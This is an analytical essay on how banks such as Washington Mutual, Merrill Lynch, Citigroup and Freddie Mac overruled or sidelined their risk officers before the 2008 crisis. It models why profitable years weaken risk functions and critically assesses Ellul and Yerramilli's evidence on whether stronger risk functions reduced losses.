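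WaMu changed its strategy while Vanasek was in the post. It had mostly made ordinary mortgages, and from 1999 to 2003 it lost less than a tenth of 1% on them. It then moved towards subprime loans and other mortgages that earned it more. The Los Angeles Times' *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, said the bank made eight times as much from selling a subprime loan as a traditional fixed-rate one. An officer who wanted fewer subprime loans was therefore asking WaMu to sell less of its most profitable product.

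Vanasek (2010), in *Statement of James G. Vanasek*, says he repeatedly tried to cap the share of subprime and other high-risk loans, and to limit loans for which the bank did not verify the borrower's income. He halted lending on homes that the owners did not live in when speculators drove up these loans' share of the total. At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive rallied thousands of managers with the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes". Vanasek spoke next and told them the slogan needed to be balanced with "The Wisdom of No". Many colleagues thought this was very risky for his career.

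In the same year, Vanasek proposed to the chairman and chief executive, Kerry Killinger, that WaMu buy a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal disowning practices such as lending subprime borrowers the whole price of a house. He admitted that the bank would lose market share and some of its loan officers, who often threatened to leave for competitors if WaMu rejected the loan applications they submitted. He never received a response.

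Risk officers also lost arguments to people outside the bank. Vanasek wanted to keep WaMu's $1.8 billion reserve against future losses, but the external auditor made him cut it by $500 million, or WaMu would have lost its audit certification. Accountants and securities regulators wanted reserves to reflect recent losses, which were low because house prices were still rising. Even a risk officer with his chief executive's full support could have lost that argument.

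Vanasek lost most of his arguments but kept his post until he retired in December 2005, and he does not claim in his statement that anyone forced him out. He also doubted how much his limits had achieved without solid support from the bank's executives, because managers in the mortgage business allowed and even encouraged exceptions to lending policy.

When Cathcart arrived, the risk department was, in his words, isolated from the rest of the business. His written testimony, *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (Cathcart, 2010), describes how he placed risk managers in each of the four business units, capped lending in California and tightened the standards for subprime loans. He also sent the board and senior managers many reports on weak controls, especially at Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime lender. New subprime lending fell in 2006, partly because of the stricter rules, and the subprime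 portfolio never reached the size planned in the 2005 strategy.

Cathcart's statement is less clear about another dangerous product, the option adjustable-rate mortgage, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due. If a month's interest was $1,500 and the borrower paid $1,000, WaMu added the missing $500 to the debt. Although Cathcart had seen the danger in subprime lending earlier, he calls these loans a significant factor in the bank's failure "in hindsight" and does not claim to have opposed them at the time.

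WaMu's managers began to exclude Cathcart as losses grew in late 2007. They left him out of meetings with financial advisers about the crisis, stopped sending him board papers in advance and dropped him from the agendas of board meetings. Cathcart told senators that he was "fully isolated" by January 2008 (KPBS, 2010). He worried that neither the directors nor the bank's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was seeing up-to-date estimates of the losses, and he took his concerns to both. In February 2008 he told a director that senior managers had marginalized him so much that he could no longer do his job. Killinger fired him within several weeks.

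The short interval makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it. In his public defense, Killinger said more about the bank than about Cathcart's dismissal. He told the senators that the government had treated WaMu unfairly and had helped firms that were "too clubby to fail". In *Written Statement of Kerry K. Killinger* (2010), he also stressed the bank's many successes and solid results over most of his 18 years in charge. The board dismissed him in September 2008, two weeks before the bank failed.

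Both risk officers testified after the collapse, when each had reason to emphasize his own warnings. Their testimony is still better evidence than most former officers can offer. WaMu's former general auditor, Randy Melby, testified alongside them, and all three confirmed much of what the Senate's investigators had found. The two risk officers also made unflattering admissions, including Cathcart's, in hindsight, about option mortgages.

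WaMu had made most of the bad loans by the time Cathcart was isolated, so his isolation did not cause the losses. With better access, he could have given the board and the supervisor a more accurate picture a few months earlier. Vanasek's defeats probably cost the bank more, even though he kept his job, because a firm cap on high-risk lending in 2004 and 2005 could have kept many of those loans off its books.

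### Merrill Lynch's cautious manager and its market risk officer

Like UBS, the New York investment bank Merrill Lynch kept the top tranches of the CDOs it created. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), set up by Congress, listed Merrill with Citigroup and UBS among the CDO arrangers with the greatest losses. According to HousingWire, the commission described $30.4 billion of mortgage-related securities at Merrill, a figure that "startled" the chief executive, Stanley O'Neal.

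Jeff Kronthal ran the Merrill business that made these securities, though he is often described as a risk officer whom the bank fired for warning about them. The fullest published account is *All the Devils Are Here* (2010), by the journalists Bethany McLean and Joe Nocera, who interviewed many former Merrill employees. In their telling, Kronthal wanted to limit how much CDO risk the bank kept. Merrill removed him in July 2006 and gave the fixed-income business to Osman Semerci, whose experience was in sales. The bank's CDO holdings then grew quickly.

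The warning was right, and it came early enough to matter. It is less certain that Kronthal was removed because of his caution. A bank that wants a bigger share of a profitable market may replace a cautious manager with a more aggressive one without meaning to punish him. The effect on Merrill's CDO position would be much the same, but we would learn less about how the bank treated objections. The FCIC recorded an interview with Kronthal, so investigators heard his side directly.

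John Breit managed market risk at Merrill Lynch. According to McLean and Nocera, he resigned in protest when a reorganization took away his access to the board's directors, but an executive persuaded him to come back. The mortgage traders who took over in 2006 refused to give him even basic information about their holdings, so he had to estimate the losses himself. When Stan O'Neal, the chief executive, asked to see him in September 2007, Breit told him that Merrill could lose $6 billion or more. The following month the bank announced $7.9 billion of losses on CDOs and subprime mortgages.

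Breit lost his access before he gave that warning, so the warning cannot have been the reason. His story is better evidence of what happens to a bank after it sidelines a risk officer. The traders had the information and the risk manager knew how to interpret it, but neither gave O'Neal the full picture until most of the damage had happened. Much of the story depends on Breit's recollection, although the losses Merrill announced soon afterwards support his estimate.

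### Richard Bowen's 220 staff at Citigroup

Citigroup kept Richard Bowen on after he complained but left him with almost nobody to supervise. Bowen was a chief underwriter in the consumer lending business, where his staff checked the quality of mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders and mostly resold. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in April 2010 that in mid-2006 he had found that about 60% of these loans were defective, meaning they broke Citigroup's own rules or lacked required documents. By 2007, he said, the proportion had passed 80%.

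A loan could be defective even if the borrower repaid it. Citigroup was at risk because it had promised buyers that the loans met certain standards, and they could make it take back those that did not. Bowen reported the problem to his managers for more than a year. On 3 November 2007 he sent an urgent email to Robert Rubin, the chairman of the bank's executive committee, and to other senior executives, including the chief risk officer.

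Bowen testified that after he alerted management, the number of people he supervised fell from 220 to two. His bonus and performance rating also dropped. Citigroup said it investigated his claims and changed its system for reviewing loans. Rubin remembered the email and said the bank had acted on it promptly. Both accounts could be true, since a bank can correct a fault and still punish the person who reported it.

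Bowen's email survives, so the date and content of his warning are more certain than in most of these cases. The evidence for why he was demoted is mainly his own testimony. He was also warning about a secondary risk, the loans Citigroup sold to others, while the bank's largest losses came from super senior CDO tranches it had kept. Both problems came from careless mortgage lending, but fixing everything Bowen described would still have left the bank with its CDOs.

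### David Andrukonis at Freddie Mac

Freddie Mac is a government-chartered company that buys and guarantees mortgages. The Treasury and Freddie Mac's regulator took control of it in September 2008. Its chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, told The New York Times that he had warned the chief executive, Richard Syron, in mid-2004 that the company was buying bad loans. He worried most about mortgages granted without a check on the borrower's income or assets. Andrukonis recalled Syron replying that Freddie Mac could not afford to say no to anyone.

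The newspaper reported in August 2008 that two other people familiar with a memo to Syron supported this account of the warning. Internal emails released by a House committee that December also showed risk staff urging the company to leave that part of the market. Syron defended himself by saying that shareholders, the regulator and Congress made contradictory demands on him, including demands to support more home buyers. Unlike a bank's chief executive, he did have a public mission that favored buying more loans.

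It is uncertain whether Andrukonis lost his job because of his warning. The New York Times reported that he left in 2005 to become a teacher, but Henry Waxman, the House committee's chairman, said Freddie Mac had fired him. The warning was among the most accurate, since loans with poor documentation later produced a large share of Freddie Mac's credit losses.

### The five firms compared

| Firm and people | Warning | What happened | Firm's account | Did the warning match the main losses? | Evidence |
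|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HBOS:** Moore, head of group regulatory risk | 2004: retail sales culture and pace of growth | Chief executive dismissed him, November 2004 | Restructuring; KPMG blamed poor relationships | Mostly not; they came largely from corporate lending | Strong on the dismissal, disputed on the reason |
| **Merrill Lynch:** Kronthal, business head; Breit, market risk manager | Kronthal, by 2006: limit CDO risk. Breit, September 2007: losses of $6 billion or more | Kronthal removed, 2006; Breit resigned, returned and lost access | Reasons unclear | Yes, but Breit's came late | Mostly former employees' recollections |
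| **Washington Mutual:** Vanasek and Cathcart, chief risk officers | Vanasek, 2004–05: high-risk mortgages. Cathcart, 2006–08: weak controls and rising losses | Vanasek retired, 2005; Cathcart lost access and then his job, 2008 | Killinger defended the bank's record | Yes | Strong: testimony that other evidence supports |
| **Citigroup:** Bowen, chief underwriter | 2006–07: defective mortgages | Lost nearly all his staff | Investigated and changed its reviews | Partly; the largest were on CDOs | Strong on the warning, weaker on the reason for the demotion |
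| **Freddie Mac:** Andrukonis, chief risk officer | 2004: loans without checks on income or assets | Left in 2005; accounts differ on whether the company fired him | Conflicting public and commercial demands | Yes | Good on the warning, weak on the departure |

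## Why do good years weaken the people who check for risk?

A risk officer who restrains a profitable desk costs the bank money immediately. The benefit is avoiding a possible later loss, but in a good year nobody can tell whether that loss would have happened without the restraint. This puts risk officers at a disadvantage even where executives are honest and sensible, and bonuses, competition and the standing of successful traders increase that disadvantage. But this does not prove that executives are wrong whenever they overrule a risk officer.

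### Two desks with the same record

Suppose a hypothetical bank has two trading desks. The safe one earns $100 million every year. The risky one also earns $100 million in 95% of years but loses $3 billion in the other 5%, so on average it loses $55 million a year.

An executive thinks a trading desk is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then sees it make steady profits for five years. A safe desk would always produce that record. A dangerous desk has a 95% chance of a steady profit each year, so it would produce the same record 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). The chance that the desk is dangerous therefore falls only from 50% to about 44% (0.77 divided by 1.77). It would take 58 years of steady profits to bring that chance below 5%.

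Suppose a risk officer sets a limit that halves the dangerous desk's position. The limit reduces the desk's profit by $50 million in a good year and its loss by $1.5 billion in a bad one, which leaves the bank $27.5 million a year better off on average. But after five good years, the accounts show that the officer has cost the bank $250 million, and they don't yet show any benefit.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had a record much like this. From March 1994 to December 1997 it lost money in only eight months, and never more than 2.9% in a month, according to Stulz. In August and September 1998 it lost most of its capital. A good record is also weak evidence of safety for a bank that tries to hold enough capital to survive all but the rarest losses. *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks* (Stulz 2014) gives the example of a bank that wants no more than a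 0.06% chance of failing in a year. The bank would learn almost nothing about whether it had met that target from five years without a loss big enough to make it fail.

Risk is easier to judge when warning signs appear before the big loss. Mortgage lenders can check loan files and count missed payments, so they don't have to rely on profits alone. But a lack of evidence doesn't fully explain why risk officers lost arguments, because some lost even with this kind of information. Richard Bowen at Citigroup reported that most of the loans his staff checked were defective, and he lost nearly all of his staff.

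Risk officers may get no credit even when events prove them right. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, studied risk managers at seven banks, whose names she disguised. The deputy chief risk officer of "Bank E" told her that colleagues grumbled when he refused a loan to an American sugar company because its business depended on government subsidies. The subsidies later ended and the company failed, but "nobody gave me a high five when the company went under."

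### Bonuses that traders keep after a loss

Traders typically receive a share of their profits but do not have to cover a share of later losses. Suppose the head of the dangerous desk gets 10% of its profit in good years and nothing in bad ones. On average, she earns $9.5 million a year from a business that loses the bank $55 million a year before her bonus. A limit that halves the position also halves her pay, so she has a strong reason to fight it. If her manager's bonus depends on the division's profit, he has a similar reason to support her.

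Stulz describes a trader who sells insurance against a rare event for less than it is worth. If the event happens, he gets no bonus anyway, and if it doesn't, the premiums increase his bonus. UBS's bonus rules, which took no formal account of the quality of earnings, rewarded the same kind of trade. At "Bank D", a senior risk officer told Mikes that the heads of local businesses were not rewarded for being overly conservative, because the bank paid them on results.

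Bonuses explain the behavior of top executives less well. Senior managers at Bear Stearns and Lehman owned hundreds of millions of dollars of their firms' shares, and LTCM's partners had almost $2 billion of their own money in the fund, so they had plenty to lose. Stulz also cites research showing that banks whose managers held larger stakes did worse in the crisis than other banks. This suggests that many chief executives did not think they were gambling with other people's money. They may have looked at several good years and concluded that their firms were safe.

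### When an independent risk manager still fails

One remedy is to pay risk managers so that they gain less than traders do from a risky trade. *Financial Risk Management*, a 2009 paper by the economists Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, uses a model to show when this works. The model has one trader, one risk manager and two assets. Each asset makes money in one of two equally likely states of the world and loses money in the other. The two assets are worth the same on average, but the risky one can gain more and lose more.

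The events happen in this order:

1. Both people see a public signal about which state is coming. It is right with probability *q*, which is more than one half.
2. The trader picks an asset.
3. The risk manager learns how much it will cost to tie up the bank's capital in the trade, and approves or refuses it.
4. The asset pays off or fails. Neither person is penalized for a failure.

The trader always prefers the risky asset if the chances are equal, because she shares its larger gain and none of its loss. The bank wants her to follow the signal. She will do so when it points to the safer asset only if

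*q* × *F*(*q* × *h*₂) × *g*₂ > (1 − *q*) × *F*((1 − *q*) × *h*₁) × *g*₁

*g*₁ and *g*₂ are the trader's rewards if the risky or the safer asset succeeds, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the risk manager's. *F* is the probability that the risk manager approves, which he does when the cost of capital is below the reward he expects. The left side is the trader's expected reward from the safer asset, and the right side is her expected reward from picking the risky one against the evidence.

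The risk manager improves the trader's choices because she expects him to refuse bad trades. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, his reward is 1 whichever asset succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. He then has a 70% chance of approving the asset that fits the signal and a 30% chance of approving the other. When the signal favors the safer asset, the trader compares 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times her reward for that asset with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times her reward for the risky one. She follows the signal unless the risky asset would pay her more than 5.4 times as much. If nobody could refuse her trades, she would abandon the signal at 2.3 times.

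This protection weakens if the trader's bonus grows faster with large gains, because the bonus may then pass the 5.4 threshold. It also weakens if the risk manager shares in those gains. If his reward for the risky asset doubles to 2, he approves it 60% of the time against the signal, and the threshold falls to 2.7. Riskier assets have a similar effect even when his pay is flat. If the risky asset's possible gain and loss increase by the same amount, its average value stays the same, but the trader cares only about the gain.

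The trader may also be able to offer the risk manager something, such as a well-paid job on the desk. This can get the wrong trade approved in some cases where the signal would otherwise have been followed. As the gap between their rewards for the risky asset grows, the trader can offer more, and the range of such cases widens. A separate reporting line does not prevent this. Stulz makes the same point about a risk manager who hopes to join the business he monitors.

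Landier and colleagues also propose charging more for capital when a trade goes against the signal. A large enough surcharge always makes the trader choose correctly. In practice, a bank could base it on the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. But if investors demand unusually little, the surcharge is too small to work. This part of the model bears most directly on good years, because calm markets can reduce the surcharge while large profits increase traders' bonuses.

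The model covers one trade, so it cannot show how a risk manager loses influence over several years. It has no rare disasters, no private knowledge for the trader and no chief executive who can overrule or fire the risk manager. It therefore leaves out most of what happened to the officers at Washington Mutual and HBOS. But it does show that a risk manager may fail even when nobody can reverse his veto.

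The evidence that job offers influence risk managers is thin. Landier and colleagues mention Jérôme Kerviel, who worked in the back office of the French bank Société Générale, which processes trades, before becoming a trader there and losing about €5 billion. The bank's inquiry described collusion by an employee who handled his trades, but the case involved fraud rather than ordinary approval of a trade. A better test would use personnel records to see whether risk managers approved more trades from desks they later joined.

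### Risk staff as a cost

A trading desk reports revenue, while the risk function reports mainly expenses. During a boom, the desk can justify hiring by pointing to last year's profit, but the risk function has to point to losses that have not happened. Understaffed risk officers then find fewer problems, which makes the function look even less useful. Angela Smith's complaint about resources at HBOS fits this pattern.

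Shareholders may not have pushed executives to spend more on risk management. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the strength of an American bank's risk function and its stock returns outside the crisis years.

But there is evidence that risk functions did not shrink during the boom, which suggests that cost was not the main problem. Mikes describes two decades in which risk management gained ground in banking, and Lehman had a large risk staff when it failed. Ellul and Yerramilli consider another possibility, that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but leave the real power with the trading desks. Headcount could then rise without risk officers gaining influence. To tell whether a bank is understaffing its risk function, we would need to compare the number of staff with the volume and complexity of the trades they check.

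Treating risk officers purely as a cost is also a mistake in principle. Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management* that good risk management lets a firm take on riskier projects than it otherwise could. Stulz agrees that risk management can create value, but warns that a bank can spend too much on it as well as too little.

### Knowledge and status

When a trading desk attacks a risk officer's method, executives who can't assess the method themselves have to decide whom to trust. The desk already knows its own trades better than the officer does, and profits also give it status, because executives tend to believe people who have been making money.

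Mikes saw the results of such a fight at "Fraser Bank". The bank calculated how much capital each business unit needed to absorb the losses of a very bad year, and judged units by their profit after charging them for that capital. The team that did these calculations thought some units were taking more risk than the existing method captured, and proposed a new method. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, called its new charge unacceptably high. The dispute lasted two years. The unit's experts said no other bank used the method and accused the team's head of pursuing a vendetta. He and his team eventually left the bank.

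His replacement had a PhD in physics and came from the unit that had defeated him. He brought the most powerful units into a steering group, which settled on a method close to the industry average and approved it unanimously in November 2002. Charges rose across the bank, but no division faced a radical change.

This is good evidence that a profitable unit can defeat a risk team, although Mikes does not establish that the first team's numbers were right. The compromise also had merits, because a method every unit accepts may restrain the units more than a better one they refuse to use. The risk function gained influence over how the bank measured performance, but it may have charged the fastest-growing unit less than it wanted.

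At Union Bank of Switzerland, one of the two banks that later formed UBS, a successful group of traders avoided having its risks measured. In the second half of the 1990s, the bank was building systems to add up its trading risks. The group traded equity derivatives (contracts whose value depends on share prices) on different computers, which it would have had to replace to join the system. Top managers decided it was more important that the traders keep making money. Stulz reports that the group soon lost a large sum, which helped push the bank into its merger.

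Risk officers' status does not depend on profits alone. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) is a five-year study of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. In *How experts gain influence*, an article on the same banks, Mikes, Hall and Millo observe that the two risk functions had the same influence in theory. In practice, Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was barely visible outside its own specialty. According to Stulz's summary of the research, people who favored formal measures came to dominate Anglo's risk function, but the function had no influence on the bank's main decisions.

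The researchers attribute much of the difference to how risk managers worked, including whether they built personal connections with decision-makers and kept adapting their tools while working with them. This counts against the idea that good years inevitably leave risk managers powerless. But two banks are too few to separate the effect of risk managers' skills from that of executives' willingness to listen.

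Mikes's other cases suggest that this willingness rises after losses. At "Goethebank", top managers were more inclined to listen to the risk officers because the bank was recovering from strategic mistakes and financial losses. At Bank E, where a single large loan could destroy the bank, risk officers had to sign off on every deal. Executives at both banks could easily imagine a disaster, which is harder to do after a few profitable years.

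Risk officers who try to make up for low status by acting like police may learn less. Stulz warns that trading desks withhold information from such officers, so they may find out about new risks too late. Officers who stay close to the desk learn more, but they are easier to charm or to tempt with a job.

### Competitors that grow faster

Suppose ten competing banks each run a trading desk that risks a large loss, and an eleventh runs the same kind of desk at half the size. If the losses occur independently, seven or eight of the ten will have had none after five years, and each of those will have earned twice as much from the business as the cautious bank. In a real boom the desks would hold similar assets, so all ten might look better than the cautious bank until they failed together. Shareholders who compare profits will ask the cautious bank's executives what they are doing wrong, and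 the executives will ask the risk officers.

Bank D's chief risk officer told Mikes that his bank tended to underperform in good times and that people then thought it "horribly conservative, boring, under-leveraged." Investors before the crisis seem to have felt similarly, as Stulz cites a study which found that institutional investors preferred the banks that took more risk. Bouvard and Lee (2019), in *Competition Theory of Risk Management Failures*, treat competition itself as a cause of such failures.

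A firm's past success can pressure it to take more risk, just as a competitor can. LTCM earned its investors 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. Its managers did not want to run a business that made only 17%, so at the end of 1997 they returned about 36% of the fund's capital and relied more on borrowed money. The extra borrowing would have raised the return on the remaining capital if the fund's trades had done well, but it made the losses worse in 1998.

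Competition does not force every bank to take the same risks as its rivals. Bank D stayed cautious and survived, and some of UBS's competitors were selling mortgage securities while UBS was still buying. Stulz points out that banks which rely heavily on deposits or long-term customers may lose little by taking too little risk, while others lose a great deal. If competition is what weakens risk officers, they should have lost more influence at the banks that had more to lose from caution. A bank's business also affects how much risk its owners want, so a comparison of the two kinds of bank would need to account for that.

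### When exceptions become the rule

A trading desk with good opportunities reaches its risk limit and asks for a small increase. Nothing bad has happened, so the bank agrees. The next request starts from the new limit, and the desk can cite the last approval to support it. Five increases of 10% each raise the limit by 61%, though nobody had to approve an increase of that size.

A senior risk officer at Bank D told Mikes about "condition creep", in which lending terms the bank would have rejected two years earlier became acceptable as money grew easier to borrow and everyone had more capacity to lend. Risk officers found it difficult to be the first to call for more caution. Once the crisis came, a manager who exceeded his growth plan in the first two months of the year had to explain himself, when previously he would have been praised. Bank D's risk officers expected the influence they had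 gained to fade when capital became plentiful again.

A bank can have good reason to raise a risk limit. Stulz argues that limits should move as opportunities change, and that risk managers must know when to let a desk exceed one. But if the bank's total risk appetite stays the same, an increase for one desk requires a cut somewhere else. When limits are flexible rather than eroding, the bank rejects some requests, lets temporary waivers expire and matches increases with cuts. At Lehman, executives raised limits that the growing business had already broken. UBS did reject requests for higher limits, so creeping exceptions explain less there.

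### When executives may rightly overrule a risk officer

Stulz argues that the board and top management should choose a bank's risks, and that they may knowingly accept a danger that later causes a huge loss. He objects to much of the criticism of banks on these grounds.

The two-desk example supports him more than it might seem to. After five clean years, the executive thinks there is a 44% chance that her desk is dangerous. A limit that halves the desk's position would save the bank an average of $27.5 million a year if the desk is dangerous, but would cost $50 million a year if it is safe. She should therefore expect the limit to cost about $16 million a year on average, which gives her a good reason to refuse it.

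A large loss can do further damage, for example by forcing the bank to sell assets at poor prices or by driving away customers and staff. If losing $3 billion cost the bank an extra $1 billion in this way, but losing $1.5 billion did not, the limit would be worth about $6 million a year. The right decision depends on an estimate that sensible people could disagree about.

Stulz's objection applies only to decisions to take a known risk, so it does not cover executives who never received an estimate of the risk or preferred not to have one. It also concerns only what is best for shareholders. Stulz accepts that a bank may take more risk than is good for society, because its owners do not bear the full cost when its failure damages other banks. That is a reason for regulation, but it does not mean that the bank has sidelined its risk officers.

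It is legitimate to overrule a risk officer if the people deciding have seen the full objection, including how much the bank could lose, while they can still change course. They should be responsible for the whole bank rather than for the desk that wants the trade, and should record why they accept the risk and how it fits within the bank's risk appetite. Afterwards, the officer should still have the post, staff and information needed to object again. Executives sideline the risk function when they hide or dilute the objection, leave the decision to people whose bonuses depend on it, or punish the officer, even if the trade makes money.

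By this standard, the managers of Union Bank of Switzerland had the authority to leave the traders' computers alone, but they could not have been accepting a known risk, because they had chosen not to measure it. Washington Mutual sidelined Ronald Cathcart by excluding him from meetings, whether or not his loss estimates were sound. James Vanasek's defeats at the same bank are harder to judge. He kept his post and could put his case to the chief executive, but managers in the mortgage business undermined the limits he obtained.

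## Did banks with stronger risk functions lose less in the crisis?

In 2007 and 2008, American banks whose risk officers had more rank and pay, and whose directors watched risk more closely, did better than similar banks. Their share prices fell less, fewer of their loans went bad, and they earned more. It is much less certain that the risk officers were the reason, because a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans.

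We need this kind of comparison because most of the cases so far come from banks that failed or nearly failed. Suppose executives at 100 of 200 banks ignore a warning from a risk officer, the warnings are pure guesswork, and 20 of the 200 banks later collapse. Investigators who visit only those 20 will find about ten ignored warnings, which looks damning, but they would have found about 90 more at the 180 banks that survived.

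### Scoring a risk function

The main study is by Ellul and Yerramilli, and the Journal of Finance published it in 2013. It covers 72 listed companies from among the 100 largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, at the end of 2007. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets. For every year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers searched annual reports and regulatory filings for six facts:

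- whether the bank had a CRO, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole bank
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
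- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined the six into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which weights them so that a single score captures as much of their variation as possible. The average score was about 0.60, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.28. Over 2005 and 2006, Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, followed by JPMorgan Chase with 1.18. Bank of America scored 0.79 and Citigroup 0.48, about one standard deviation apart. Corus Bankshares, a Chicago property lender that failed in 2009, came last with 0.14.

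The pay figure is partly a guess. Companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so for a CRO outside that group the researchers took the fifth-highest salary as a share of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. If the fifth executive earned 25% of what the chief executive did, the CRO counted as earning 24%, even if the true figure was 10%. This makes weak risk officers look stronger than they were and should make any benefit of strong ones harder to detect.

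A more serious weakness is that the index measures position rather than influence. It ignores the size of the risk staff, so Lehman's large and well-regarded one would not raise its score. At some smaller banks, it treats a chief lending officer, whose job is to make loans, as the CRO. A bank that left its CRO out of meetings, as Washington Mutual did with Ronald Cathcart, would keep its score until the CRO lost his job or rank. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 paper, raises the same doubt about the risk committees and CROs that American law has required since the crisis.

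The yearly averages offer slight evidence of sidelining before the crisis. Between 2005 and 2007, the share of banks with a CRO rose from 92% to 97%, but the share in which the CRO was an executive officer fell from 63% to 49%. The sample had about 70 banks, so the fall amounts to roughly ten of them, and the figures do not explain why it happened.

### Results for 2007 and 2008

Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk by averaging the losses on its shares over their worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. The average across the whole sample was 4.7%. Unlike VaR, this measure reflects the size of the losses on the worst days. But it measures shareholders' losses rather than a trading desk's, so it also reflects investors' fears and their expectations of a government rescue.

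For the crisis years, they estimated an equation of this form:

outcome in 2007 or 2008 = *a* + *b* × (average index in 2005–06) + (effects of the bank's characteristics in 2006) + (effect of the year)

The characteristics included size, profitability, capital, bad loans, and how much the bank relied on deposits and lending. The key number, *b*, estimates how much better or worse a bank with a higher index did than one with a lower index and the same characteristics. A second set of equations covered 1995 to 2010 and related each year's worst-day losses to the previous year's index.

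The table shows the main estimates as the difference associated with a score one standard deviation higher on the index. One standard deviation is slightly less than the gap between Citigroup's and Bank of America's scores.

| Outcome | Difference for a bank with the stronger risk function |
|---|---|
| Average loss on the worst days, 2007–08 | 0.8 percentage points smaller |
| Annual return on the bank's shares, 2007–08 | 9 percentage points higher |
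| Annual income as a share of assets, 2007–08 | 0.5 percentage points higher |
| Bad loans as a share of assets, 2007–08 | 0.5 percentage points lower |
| Average loss on the worst days, 1995–2010, comparing different banks | 0.25 percentage points smaller |
| Average loss on the worst days, 1995–2010, comparing a bank with itself in other years | 0.6 percentage points smaller |

For a bank with $100 billion of assets, the income difference would be almost $500 million a year, and the bank would have about $500 million less in bad loans. But the improvement in the worst days was only about a tenth of the average crisis loss, so a strong risk function went with a somewhat milder crisis. The researchers urge caution about the size of the crisis estimates, which come from a simple comparison of different banks in two unusual years.

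Some individual banks also fit the pattern poorly. Wachovia had an above-average score of 0.83 and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. Commerce Bancshares, a regional bank in Missouri, scored slightly below Citigroup and stayed profitable.

The 2012 version of Ellul and Yerramilli's study found no clear link between a bank's index and either its holdings of mortgage securities without government backing or its derivatives trading. Their May 2010 draft had reported that banks with a high index had less of both, which would be the obvious way for a risk officer to save a bank money. But the largest banks held far more of these mortgage securities than their size alone would suggest, and once the 2012 version allowed for this, the link between the securities and the index was too weak to distinguish from chance. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that strong risk officers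 kept banks out of the securities that ruined UBS's results. The finding on bad loans fits better with restraint in ordinary lending.

The study also replaced the index with two separate measures, one for the CRO's relative pay and one for the board committee's experience and activity. The higher income during the crisis was associated mainly with the CRO's pay, while the fewer bad loans, milder worst days and better share returns were associated mainly with the board committee measure. Raising a risk officer's rank might therefore achieve much less than the combined index suggests unless the directors also meet often and understand the business.

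### Cautious banks and powerful risk officers

A bank's owners and executives choose both its risk function and its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli describe two ways this could mislead us. In what they call the business model channel, a cautious bank hires a strong CRO and also buys safer assets, so the CRO gets credit for caution the bank already had. In the hedging channel, a bank that plans to take big risks hires a strong CRO to manage them. This would hide some of the good the CRO does, because the strongest risk officers would work at the riskiest banks.

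There is evidence for both the hedging channel and the business model channel. Banks with less capital had a higher index, as did banks that traded more derivatives or whose chief executives gained more from volatile share prices, which is what the hedging channel predicts. But banks with above-average worst-day losses in 1998, the year of the financial crisis that followed Russia's default, had a lower index over the following decade and improved it no faster than others. If banks were adjusting their risk functions to their risks, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened theirs most. The researchers conclude that the business model channel fits better, which makes it harder to credit the risk officers with limiting losses.

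The study also compared each bank with itself over time, from 1995 to 2010, which removes the influence of any trait that never changes, such as a permanently cautious culture. It found a larger effect than in the comparison between banks. This is the study's best way of addressing the problem, but it is fragile for two reasons.

First, banks' scores moved very little relative to each other. The study found that the bank's identity, the year and a few financial characteristics explain 95% of the variation in the index, so the comparison over time depends on the remaining 5%.

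The second is how the researchers set the index's weights. They recalculated the weights every year, so a bank's score could change even if nothing at the bank had. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (2012) repeats the analysis with fixed weights. The estimated effect within a bank falls by half and is no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced it. The same happens with a version of the index that adds whether the managers' risk committee reports to the board. The comparisons between banks hold up under both versions, so the evidence for a pattern across banks is stronger than the evidence that a bank becomes safer when it strengthens its risk function.

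A more ambitious test requires something that pushed a bank to strengthen its risk function without otherwise affecting its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli used the behavior of similar banks. They sorted banks into ten groups by size and calculated how much the other banks in each group raised their index between 1998 and 2000. A bank whose peers had made large improvements tended to have a higher index years later. They then used only the part of each bank's index that its peers' improvements predicted. A higher predicted index still went with better share returns, higher income and milder worst days, although the last two results were only marginally significant.

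This works only if the peers' improvements were not otherwise connected to how the bank fared later. The researchers point out that the 1998 crisis began in Russia and the later one in American housing, so a bank's peers in 1998 should have little to do with its mortgage losses. But banks of similar size often have similar businesses, and ten size groups provide few independent comparisons. The test makes it less likely that a sudden change in a bank's appetite for risk explains the whole result, but it doesn't rule that out.

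A further test, which allows past losses to influence both the current index and current risk, should not add much to readers' confidence in the finding. Its estimated effect is more than four times the main estimate within banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index would remove over half of the average worst-day loss, which is hard to believe. The accompanying check on the method gives a p-value of 1.000, the highest possible, which statisticians often take as a sign that the model uses too many variables for the check to work.

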